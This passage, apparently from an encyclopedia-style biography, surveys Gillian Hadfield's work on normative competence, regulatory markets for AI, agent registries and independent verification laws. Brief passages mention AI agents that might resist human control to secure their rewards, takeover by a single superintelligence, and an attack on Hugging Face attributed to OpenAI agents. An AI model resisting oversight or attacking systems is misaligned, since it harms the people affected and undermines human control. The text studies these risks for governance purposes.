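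People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Differences remained when the researchers told the people labelling facts what the labels were for. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong factual label, can hurt someone.

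The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on both kinds of label. Classifiers that learned from factual labels were harsher than people and wrongly reported more violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels would.

Of the three studies, this one is the most directly relevant to AI products, but its codes were fictional, its participants all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and its classifiers were small by present standards. The difference lies in people's answers, so a larger model trained on the same factual labels would probably reproduce it. The study does not show how a current chatbot would judge if someone gave it the rule and asked for a verdict.

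In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues, again including Hadfield, tested language models on norms that the models could not have learned from text, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A model joining a group had to work out the group's norm, and the group refused to share its reasoning with anyone who broke it. The models tended to copy the group's irrelevant habits along with the rule it enforced, even when copying those habits carried a penalty. This suggests that they would probably follow a community's customs without knowing whether anyone there cared about them.

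### How alignment researchers received the idea

Researchers have adopted the premise more readily than the conclusion. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the constitution that Anthropic published this year to guide its models. In the constitution, Anthropic says that clear rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and that judgement can adapt where fixed rules cannot. Contract theorists give the same reason for leaving gaps in contracts to a judge, though Anthropic may well have reached it independently.

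The Foresight Institute, which hosted Hadfield's seminar *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment*, saw her work as offering an alternative to designing one superintelligent agent with human values. The organisers asked whether developers should build many decentralised systems that fit into the frameworks people already use to cooperate.

Others use the word alignment more narrowly. Hadfield told Patel that she had heard Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, define it as a system doing what its designer or owner intended. She thought that was mostly an engineering problem, and that buyers would enforce it by refusing products that did not work. She was concerned about everyone else the system affects.

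Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) share that concern in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argue that a ranking of preferences cannot distinguish a value from an addiction or represent a shared norm, much as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had said that a community's norms do not reduce to individual preferences. In their example, a user's wish for connection becomes "engagement" to the software, daily active users to the company and quarterly revenue to investors. But this argument counts against selling the firm to the algorithm, because software that optimized the company's wider results would be optimizing a measure even further from what the user wanted. They propose richer models of values that include people's reasons for holding them, work they describe as still mostly theoretical.

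Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, also write about contracts, but they mean the agreement that everyone affected by a decision would reach under ideal conditions. In one version, they score an arrangement by multiplying together each person's gain relative to having no agreement. Working this out takes a lot of resources, so the AI system would choose among less demanding methods, such as simulating the negotiation or applying a stored rule, by weighing each method's expected benefit against the resources it uses.

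Both approaches would send the robot round the vase, since the detour loses 2 points and prevents a loss of 20. They differ on where the missing term comes from. Levine and colleagues derive it from what the people affected would agree to, but that depends on what each could do without an agreement. If the robot's owner has a right to break the vase, the vase's owner must pay for the detour, and only an existing norm can settle who has the right. Hadfield derives the term from what the community would in fact punish. In her model with Weingast, an elite's rules may leave a peasant unprotected if the elite does not need the peasant's help, and a robot that perfectly predicted that community's reactions would break the peasant's vase.

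## OpenAI, the Toronto institute and regulatory markets, 2018–2024

Hadfield moved back to the University of Toronto in 2018. She told Patel that she was starting to work on AI and could collaborate with computer scientists there through the Vector Institute, a research centre for machine learning. That year she also became a senior policy adviser to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and held the post until 2023.

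Hadfield's curriculum vitae lists a 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers, written with Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, and a 2020 paper, written with a large group, on how developers can make claims that outsiders can verify. In 2022 OpenAI published a research agenda she co-wrote on the economic effects of models that write code.

In her longest project of the period, she adapted regulatory markets, the scheme of competing private regulators from her 2017 book, into a proposal for AI. She worked on it with Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when they published the first version and had co-founded its rival Anthropic by the second.

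### The institute in Toronto

In July 2019 the university made Hadfield the first director of its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society and the first holder of its associated chair. Goel and Regehr (2019), in *Appointment of Professor Gillian Hadfield as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute*, announced a five-year term for both posts. She gave up the directorship in 2023 and kept the chair until 2024.

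The business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman had funded the institute with a $100 million gift, the largest in the university's history, part of which went towards a new building. The institute was meant to bring scientists, social scientists and humanities scholars together to steer powerful technologies towards public ends. Vendeville (2019), in *Gillian Hadfield appointed inaugural director of U of T's Schwartz Reisman Institute*, reported Hadfield's memory of an art historian's lecture on Gothic architecture that had shaped her plans. According to the lecture, the master builders knew which steps to take but not the geometry of the whole, so the knowledge disappeared when they stopped building. Hadfield was approaching the same idea from economics, that societies store much of what they know in practices. She hoped the institute would generate new fields of research within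 ten years.

In March 2020 the Schwartz Reisman Institute appointed a research leadership team to draw up an agenda across computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. One member was Lisa Austin, who works on privacy and transparency in technology (University of Toronto Faculty of Law, 2020). Hadfield co-wrote institute reports on health data and city government in 2019 and on the certification of AI systems in 2024. She became the first social scientist at the Vector Institute to hold a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post in the national AI strategy (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *SRI Director Gillian Hadfield named Canada CIFAR AI Chair*). The ten years she allowed for new fields end in 2029.

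### Why not ordinary regulation?

A government that wants to regulate AI can write detailed rules itself or leave the details to industry. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that each approach leaves a gap.

They call the first gap the technical deficit, a lack of detail about how an AI system has to perform. Rules for older products include such detail. Under Canada's toy rules, a doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the fire then spreads 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable test exists for a "fair" AI system. Statisticians have many measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy them all. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage risks but sets no acceptable level of risk and no method for measuring it.

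Governments expect private standards bodies to supply the missing detail, so people whom voters cannot hold to account make political choices. Hadfield and Clark call this the democratic deficit. Most of the engineers on the committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work for companies that will use the standards. The public must pay to read the results. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents. This mattered little when engineers were standardising screw threads or steam boilers, because everyone agreed on aims such as preventing boiler explosions, but there is no such agreement about discrimination. An ISO report on bias offers statistical measures for a question that societies otherwise settle through legislation, courts and juries.

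China complicates the first half of this argument. A 2024 Chinese standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that China produced these requirements quickly, but say their effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown. A determined state can evidently write technical rules for AI, though it is less clear that it can write good ones and keep them up to date.

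### How the market would work

The proposal has five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. The government licenses private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, if they can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every firm in the field must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The firm chooses which one and may switch.
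4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them.
5. The government audits the results. It can attach conditions to a regulator's licence, suspend it or withdraw it if the outcomes fall short.

The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but not, supposedly, on how much safety they deliver, because their licences fix that. A regulator wins clients by finding a cheaper way to reach the required accident rate. If it cuts costs by letting the accident rate rise, it loses its licence.

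Clark and Hadfield want a market mainly because it would attract money and engineers. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they pointed out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's whole budget was about $6 billion. They expected private regulators to invest in tools that governments would not build. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might collect data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour before it caused an accident. Clark and Hadfield hoped safety researchers would leave AI companies to found such businesses, and suggested that OpenAI's safety and policy team could become one.

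### Testing models for bioweapons risk

In the 2026 article's example, the government wants to keep people from using frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to make biological weapons. Developers already use red teams, groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses, but each company decides for itself which tests are good enough.

In a regulatory market, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. It would appoint experts to grant the licences. At first they would apply a general principle that a firm's testing must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot make the model more useful to terrorists seeking certain toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine the firms often, and add more specific requirements as they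 learned. A developer could choose the firm that met the standard at the lowest cost or with the least delay. If the experts found that a firm's methods had fallen behind the latest attacks, they could withdraw its licence, and its clients would have to hire another firm.

This is a harder case than self-driving cars. Road accidents happen often enough for a government to compare regulators by their results. Biological attacks are so rare that years without one would be little evidence of a red team's quality, so the experts would have to judge its methods. That takes much of the technical skill the government was supposed to lack. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need to recruit such experts, though they hope the market would reduce the number needed. The experts would also decide how much risk the public should bear, which is the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark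 do not want to leave to engineers, though the experts would at least answer to a government.

### Competition without capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Government agencies are prone to capture too, but a private regulator has an added incentive to be lenient because leniency can win it clients. Lawmakers who later took up the idea of regulatory markets had to deal with this objection.

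Clark and Hadfield took the danger seriously and studied two failures at length in the first version of their paper. American financial rules had long required banks and funds to rely on ratings from approved credit rating agencies, and from the 1970s the companies and governments that issued bonds paid for the ratings. The government did not check the agencies' work, and it shielded them from lawsuits. In the crisis of 2008, the agencies cut whole classes of securities from the top grade to junk almost overnight. Competition did not always help. After Standard & Poor's damaged its reputation by withdrawing faulty ratings, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

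In the second case, the US aviation regulator let Boeing choose and manage the staff who certified Boeing's aircraft, and two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Government inspectors had already reported that one official was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such certification work at manufacturers but had reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year.

An example with invented figures shows how much cheating the audits would have to catch. Suppose a private regulator could make an extra $2 million by being lenient, and its licence is worth $20 million. It has a reason to stay honest only if leniency carries more than a 10% chance of losing the licence. If so many firms depended on this regulator that the government would revoke the licence in only one proven case out of four, the auditors would have to catch more than 40% of the cheating to deter it. Clark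 and Hadfield drew the same lesson from the rating agencies, which had become so embedded in financial rules that nobody believed the government would strike them off.

Hadfield and Clark therefore require private regulators to be independent, formally and informally, of the firms they oversee. There must be several regulators, and firms must be able to switch between them easily, so the government may need to cap market shares or make regulators hand over a departing client's test results. The government must also have the money and expertise to audit the regulators and the will to withdraw their licences. In return, it would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report a competitor that cheated. A regulator licensed in several countries would also find it hard to capture all their governments.

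The requirement for several regulators is a problem for the bioweapons example because few companies build frontier models. Hadfield and Clark say that if only two or three companies build a given type of AI, there will hardly be enough business to support competing regulators.

They expect a worldwide market to help with this, and to spare countries from agreeing on common rules. In one of their examples, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, similar to juries. Canada licenses all seven. Japan does not trust the juries, and the United Arab Emirates does not trust checks on training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, while one that hires a training-data auditor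 can sell only in Canada and Japan. Each country can still set its own targets, though the more the targets differ, the less the company saves by using a single regulator.

Two existing schemes come closer to the proposal than the rating agencies did, but neither tested its central claim, that competition makes private regulators invent better ways of regulating. Five countries accept a single audit of a medical-device maker by an approved private auditor, and officials check the auditors' work. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. That growth shows that companies liked the scheme, but it isn't evidence that devices became safer. In England and Wales, a 2007 law put a public board in charge of approving and supervising the bodies that regulate lawyers. New kinds of legal business gained about a third of the market within three to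 six years, but the regulators barely competed because each oversaw a particular profession. A solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have had to retrain for another profession.

### From the book to the law journal

The five steps have changed little since *Rules for a Flat World* appeared in 2017. Hadfield and Clark released their first paper on AI in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Their main example was a commercial drone whose vision software an attacker could fool. Tiny changes to a picture can make such software mistake a panda for a gibbon. A private regulator could keep a secret collection of these attacks to test its clients' models. Hadfield and Clark also suggested that if governments were slow to act, an industry consortium could license the first regulators and later hand that role to a public agency.

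The two deficits first appeared in the April 2023 version. Hadfield and Clark (2023) also argued in *Regulatory Markets* that AI disrupts regulation itself, as well as causing new harms. For example, a health agency that approves a medical device assumes that the device will stay as it was when tested, but an AI device may go on learning in the hospital. No list of AI harms would reveal this problem, but Hadfield and Clark thought that engineers who could profit from solving it might notice it.

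The law journal *Jurimetrics* published the current version in its Winter 2026 issue, with the bioweapons example and new material on China. It gives more space to the limits of the idea, including the risk that an extra layer of regulators will make the system more opaque and easier for bad actors to exploit. It omits the medical-device audits, the English legal regulators and the industry consortium. The consortium would have been hard to defend in an article that objects to letting industry set its own standards. Omitting the audits and the legal regulators is more of a loss, because the main precedents are now the rating agencies and Boeing, which are both cautionary examples.

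In April 2024, between the last two versions, Hadfield's former institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, brought together 33 experts to work out how to put the idea into practice. According to the institute's summary, *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI*, they concluded that governments needed clearer goals and more technical skill, that the market needed licensing systems and insurance, and that pilot projects should come before anything larger. As an example of progress, the institute cited the Canadian telephone company TELUS, which arranged for the firm Armilla AI to evaluate its customer-service chatbot. This is evidence that companies can buy such evaluations, but it tests little else in the proposal, because no government had set the outcome or licensed the evaluator.

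### How worried is she?

Hadfield's view of catastrophic risk follows from her theory of social order. She recalled to Patel telling AI safety researchers who feared a takeover in 2016 and 2017 that "if we're on a path to a single superintelligence, we're cooked". Such a system would need nothing from people, so it would have no reason to respond to them. If AI systems needed humans or other AI systems, she said, "then I think you're OK", because they would have a reason to develop and enforce shared rules.

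That second possibility is less comforting than she made it sound. AI systems that depended on one another but not on people could build a stable order that did nothing for humans. Humans would then be in the position of the peasant in her model with Weingast.

In 2024 Hadfield co-wrote two articles in the journal *Science*. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which had 25 authors including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, listed an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems among the dangers. She wrote "Regulating advanced artificial agents" with Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio and Stuart Russell, about agents that plan over long periods and might resist human control to secure their rewards. Because it may be impossible to test sufficiently capable agents of this kind safely, they proposed that governments prohibit developers from building them.

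That August, a few months after both articles appeared, she told Patel, "I don't really worry about rogue AI." She worried about misuse, but thought of it as a familiar problem of criminals and terrorists with a new tool. She was more afraid that companies would release large numbers of AI agents into an economy that had no legal infrastructure for them. A new company has to register, name its directors and give an address where others can sue it, but an AI agent that makes contracts has to do none of this. She wanted agents to register too, and thought the law might even have to make them legal persons or require them to hold assets. She still thought the stakes were high, and spoke of "catastrophic disruption to human societies".

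Her remarks of 2016–17 and 2024 are consistent. The early one was conditional on a single superintelligence, and by 2024 many companies were building many agents, so she could worry less about a takeover without changing her theory. The interview is harder to reconcile with the *Science* articles, because most people use "rogue AI" to mean an agent that escapes human control. Someone can support a ban on a danger they think unlikely, and an article's 25 authors need not all share every concern in it. But the article on agents had only five authors, including her, and she did not explain the difference to Patel.

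### Registering frontier models

Governments cannot prepare for the dangers of AI without knowing what companies are building. In July 2023 Hadfield, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called for a national registry of large AI models. She told Patel that developers of frontier models would have to report to governments how large each model is, what data they trained it on, what they know about its abilities and how they have evaluated it. The information would stay confidential.

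She based her argument for compulsory registration on the history of the corporation. Lawmakers invented the company as a legal fiction and let it keep secrets because secrecy encouraged investment. She thought people had come to treat this "fictional wall" as if it were real, leaving governments dependent on whatever AI companies chose to disclose. Registration would not commit a government to further rules, and she accepted that officials might decide none were needed once they could see what was happening.

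The United States briefly had something similar. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their red-team tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In their 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark cite the registry proposal as one of the tools governments will need in addition to regulatory markets, because those markets cannot reach bad actors who get hold of powerful models.

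## Johns Hopkins and the laws on independent verification, 2024–2026

Hadfield joined Johns Hopkins University in 2024, where she received her first appointment in computer science. In June 2025 the university named her Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance, a post in both its engineering school and its School of Government and Policy. She remains on the faculty of the Vector Institute in Toronto, according to AI Frontiers' *Gillian Hadfield*. Within about two years of her move to Johns Hopkins, legislators in California, Connecticut and Washington had taken up versions of her regulatory markets proposal.

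### Finding out the rules

Her research group at Johns Hopkins, the Normativity Lab, works on normative competence, the ability to work out what a community treats as acceptable and to act on it. Hadfield's theory of social order suggests that giving an AI system good values in training would not be enough. Communities disagree about what is acceptable, and a vase that is clutter in one may be sacred in another. They also have to judge new kinds of conduct, as the group in her story did when the bow maker sat down to supervise apprentices. If the group decided to welcome this, a system whose values were set before the decision would still treat the bow maker as an idler.

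An AI system that joined a community would also have to find out which classification institution its members follow and predict that institution's rulings. Hadfield's 2025 research agenda, *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, therefore covers normative institutions as well as normative competence.

Early results are not encouraging. In the 2026 experiments with invented norms, language models copied a group's irrelevant habits along with the rule the group enforced. A newcomer can reasonably copy everything to avoid giving offence, but this fails when two customs conflict and the newcomer has to know which one the group cares about.

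A system can also break a rule it has learned. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, argues that training agents to behave well is useful but insufficient, and that agents will also need external protocols and systems.

### An address for AI agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) borrowed a test from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman in which someone gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might have to commission a market survey, sign contracts with suppliers, rent warehouse space and hire people. If a supplier ships it $40,000 of goods and is never paid, the obvious defendant is the person who gave the agent the task, but the supplier has dealt only with the agent and may have no idea who that person is. In mid-2025 the problem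 seldom arose because users still had to enter their names and card details for each purchase, a step AI companies were working to remove.

Hadfield's remedy is to register agents the way companies are registered, an idea she had described to Patel in 2024. A supplier can sue a company at its registered address without tracking down the shareholders.

The contents of the register would depend on whom the law holds responsible. If legislators make the user or the developer liable, the register has to link each agent to that person. If they make the agent a legal person that can sue and be sued, the register has to record the agent's own assets as well, and the agent would need enough money or insurance to pay its debts. The law made companies legal persons because tracing every transaction back to the individuals behind an organisation is expensive, and Hadfield saw a "reasonable chance" that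 it would do the same with agents for that reason.

Anyone doing business with an AI agent would have to check its registration, much as employers check that a new hire is allowed to work in the country. An unregistered agent would find few customers, and a government could cut off a dangerous agent by suspending its registration. Suspension would work as an off-switch only for agents that need to trade with people who obey the law.

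A more detailed design came out of a workshop that Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety held in August 2026. *We Need Better Infrastructure to Govern AI Agents* (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026) describes an independent registry that ties each agent to a responsible person and issues an identifier that works like a licence plate. A seller can see that the agent has an identifier but not who is behind it. If the agent causes harm, the registry can trace the owner. Before transferring a large sum, an agent might also have to show who authorised the transfer and for what purpose. The comparison with companies is weakest on identity, because an agent can split into versions, copy itself exactly or merge with another agent, and may exist for 20 milliseconds. The registry would have to record how agents descend from one another, in something like a family tree.

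This scheme needs no new law or government body at first, and sellers may ignore the identifier, so it is easier to start than the public register in Hadfield's own article. In that article, she had pointed out that a private scheme can manage relations only among its members. The victim of a hack never agreed to deal with the agent, and a hacker has no reason to register one. Hadfield and her coauthors cite such a case, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, though investigators eventually traced it to OpenAI.

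The August article is also less favorable to legal personhood, because existing law on injuries, property and companies might be enough to hold someone accountable, and an owner could use a legally separate agent to escape liability. The question is now a practical one, since Argentina's congress is considering a bill for companies that humans own and agents run.

### From regulatory markets to IVOs

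In October 2025 Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private oversight of AI, announced that Hadfield had become a senior adviser. Fathom calls the overseers independent verification organizations (IVOs), government-approved bodies that assess AI systems or their developers. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces Fathom's model bill to Dean Ball, who modeled his "private governance" on bank supervision. Hadfield wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that she and her colleagues at Fathom had developed the IVO a decade earlier, and her 2017 book does contain the core of the idea.

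Legislators have kept the private overseers of her original design and altered most of the other terms:

| Scheme | Government's part | Compulsory? | What a verified firm gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Sets the outcome; licenses and audits the regulators | Yes | Good standing with the government |
| California's SB 813, March 2025 | Approves each certifier's own plan | No | A defence against most injury claims |
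| SB 813 as signed, September 2026 | Designates IVOs, which propose their own methods | No | Evidence that a court may weigh |
| Connecticut's pilot, 2026 | May approve up to five IVOs | No | Help in court, short of a full shield |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Licenses IVOs and sets acceptable risk | Yes, for large frontier developers | Compliance with federal law |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Licenses IVOs, which report to federal overseers | Yes, for the largest frontier developers | Compliance with federal law |

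### California's SB 813

Under the first version of the California bill, the state attorney general would approve private certifiers. Certification would be voluntary, but anyone sued over a certified product could defeat a claim for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. Each certifier would write its own plan for measuring and reducing risk. The attorney general had to find that the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", a phrase the bill did not define, and could not modify the plan. Certifiers would therefore have made many of the choices that Hadfield's design reserves for government.

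She still supported the bill, joining Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in an open letter of 21 April 2025 that praised it as the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". Politico noted in *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* that the milder bill had won over some opponents of a broader one from the year before, which the governor had vetoed.

The bill had a hearing in the California Senate eight days after the letter. The Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), applied the liability shield to a hypothetical case. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family can recover nothing from the company or the developer, because neither intended the death. The analysis also reported that Fathom, the bill's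 sponsor, considered itself one of the few bodies qualified to become certifiers.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The presumption would not apply to the company that ran the cars.

Over the next year, the bill moved closer to Hadfield's design and then away from it. The June 2026 text, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), would have had a seven-member state commission write a minimum standard and a stricter one. IVOs would have judged systems against the stricter standard, so a public body would have decided what was safe enough. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know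 enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state-written standards from the bill. The Senate gave it final approval by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, although LawAI reported in August that it had failed.

The final text dropped both the liability shield and the presumption that replaced it. An audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). California's trial lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence. No developer has to hire an IVO. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming one, and applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill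 to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law the first of its kind in the nation, though Connecticut had enacted its pilot that spring.

OpenAI endorsed the bill on the day Newsom signed it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on the company's behalf that OpenAI would prefer that Congress require such assessments, but that California could help establish the rules in the meantime. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that had opposed the bill two weeks earlier.

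The Business Software Alliance (2026) objected that California was about to approve auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed outside verification or what an audit should examine. It also feared that companies would buy audits to protect themselves once courts began to consider them, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice.

Hadfield sees the field's immaturity as a reason to create a licensed market for verification, which she expects to bring in the money and people to build better tests. In the Washington Examiner, she rejected simply paying the government to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet." A few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the strongest independent work, and they depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. But California's law gives investors little reason to fund better tests, because it doesn't require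 anyone to buy verification and offers buyers little in return.

### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut offers a stronger incentive. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a multi-year pilot, and according to LawAI, their certificates will help companies in court but not shield them completely. A bill in Ohio contains the rebuttable presumption that California dropped. Companies will have a reason to pay for verification if those with certificates win more of their cases, but courts may also rely on certificates from bodies that have tested very little.

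In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The auditors mainly check whether a developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework, whereas Hadfield wants a verifier to test the product.

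Hadfield thought Congress might require independent verification. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs and could suspend them or revoke their licences. Hadfield endorsed the draft because it made verification compulsory where the risks were catastrophic and because, by her account, the center would work with other agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk was acceptable. If an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

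This is closer to regulatory markets than any of the state laws. Hadfield described the verification as "an independent crash test of the products themselves", but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarising the draft, described something nearer to an audit. The IVOs would check that a developer complied with the act and judge whether its safety framework, governance and monitoring were adequate. A verifier could do much of this from documents and interviews. Hadfield's case for a market depends on the need to invent new tests, so it is much weaker if the work is mostly paperwork.

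The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supported the bill, arguing that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly. Clark and Hadfield's first paper, however, had used Boeing to show how badly delegated certification can go.

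Hadfield praised the June draft's arrangement, under which the government decides how much risk is acceptable. If Congress dropped this arrangement, private verifiers would have no federal standard to test against.

### Who pays the verifier?

The strongest objection to these schemes is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. LawAI argues that this rewards lenient verifiers. California tried to limit the problem by forbidding any payment that depends on the result, while letting IVOs charge market rates. A developer can still hire a different IVO the next year.

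LawAI would make developers buy liability insurance instead. The developer would still choose the insurer, but the insurer would have to pay for any harm the policy covered. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy covers $500 million of harm and that poor safeguards raise the chance of a full claim from 1% to 3% a year. Poor safeguards then add $10 million to the insurer's expected annual losses, so it has a reason to raise the premium or insist on better safeguards. A verifier that earns a fee and bears none of the loss has no such reason to insist on better safeguards unless it fears losing its licence. LawAI points to car insurers, which reduce their losses through safety training and devices that monitor driving.

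The insurer has a financial incentive to prevent losses only up to the policy limit. If a disaster would cost $50 billion, the insurer in this example still loses only $500 million, so insurance is weakest for the catastrophic risks that worry legislators most. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman also argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risk until governments settle who is liable for it. Freedman is Fathom's chief executive, so he has an interest in the answer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls they claim to have exist.

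That is a reason to have verifiers, but not to let developers choose them. An insurer could hire the IVO instead, and would lose money if it picked a lax one. Hadfield and Freedman come close to this when they suggest that insurers offer lower premiums to verified developers.

In her 2026 article on legal infrastructure, Hadfield counts private regulators' desire to please their clients as a benefit, so long as the threat of losing a licence keeps the regulators from cutting safety along with costs. She thinks they are probably no easier to capture than public regulators, who can be influenced by campaign money and the hope of jobs in industry. But she writes that the model's integrity "rests entirely on the capacity of government to regulate" them.

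She and Freedman state the same condition as two jobs only a government can do, which are deciding what outcomes the public wants and granting and withdrawing licences. The IVOs, not the developers, would design and run the tests. This is a fair answer for the June federal draft if the federal center proves competent. It is a much weaker answer for California's law, which sets no outcomes. The 2025 bill would have let the attorney general remove a certifier whose certified product caused significant harm. The final law requires the agency to consider an IVO's conflicts of interest, competence and honesty, but does not list harm from a product the IVO has assessed among the factors.

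Hadfield and Freedman also warn that voluntary self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules by giving the appearance of accountability. California's framework carries some of the same risk, although it is not quite self-regulation because the state approves the verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. States have set up parts of the voluntary system, but Congress has not yet passed the compulsory part.

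In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed a smaller change. Governments could pay evaluators directly or arrange a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer for its income. That would weaken the financial tie LawAI objects to, but it might also reduce the competition for clients that Hadfield relies on to produce cheaper and better methods.
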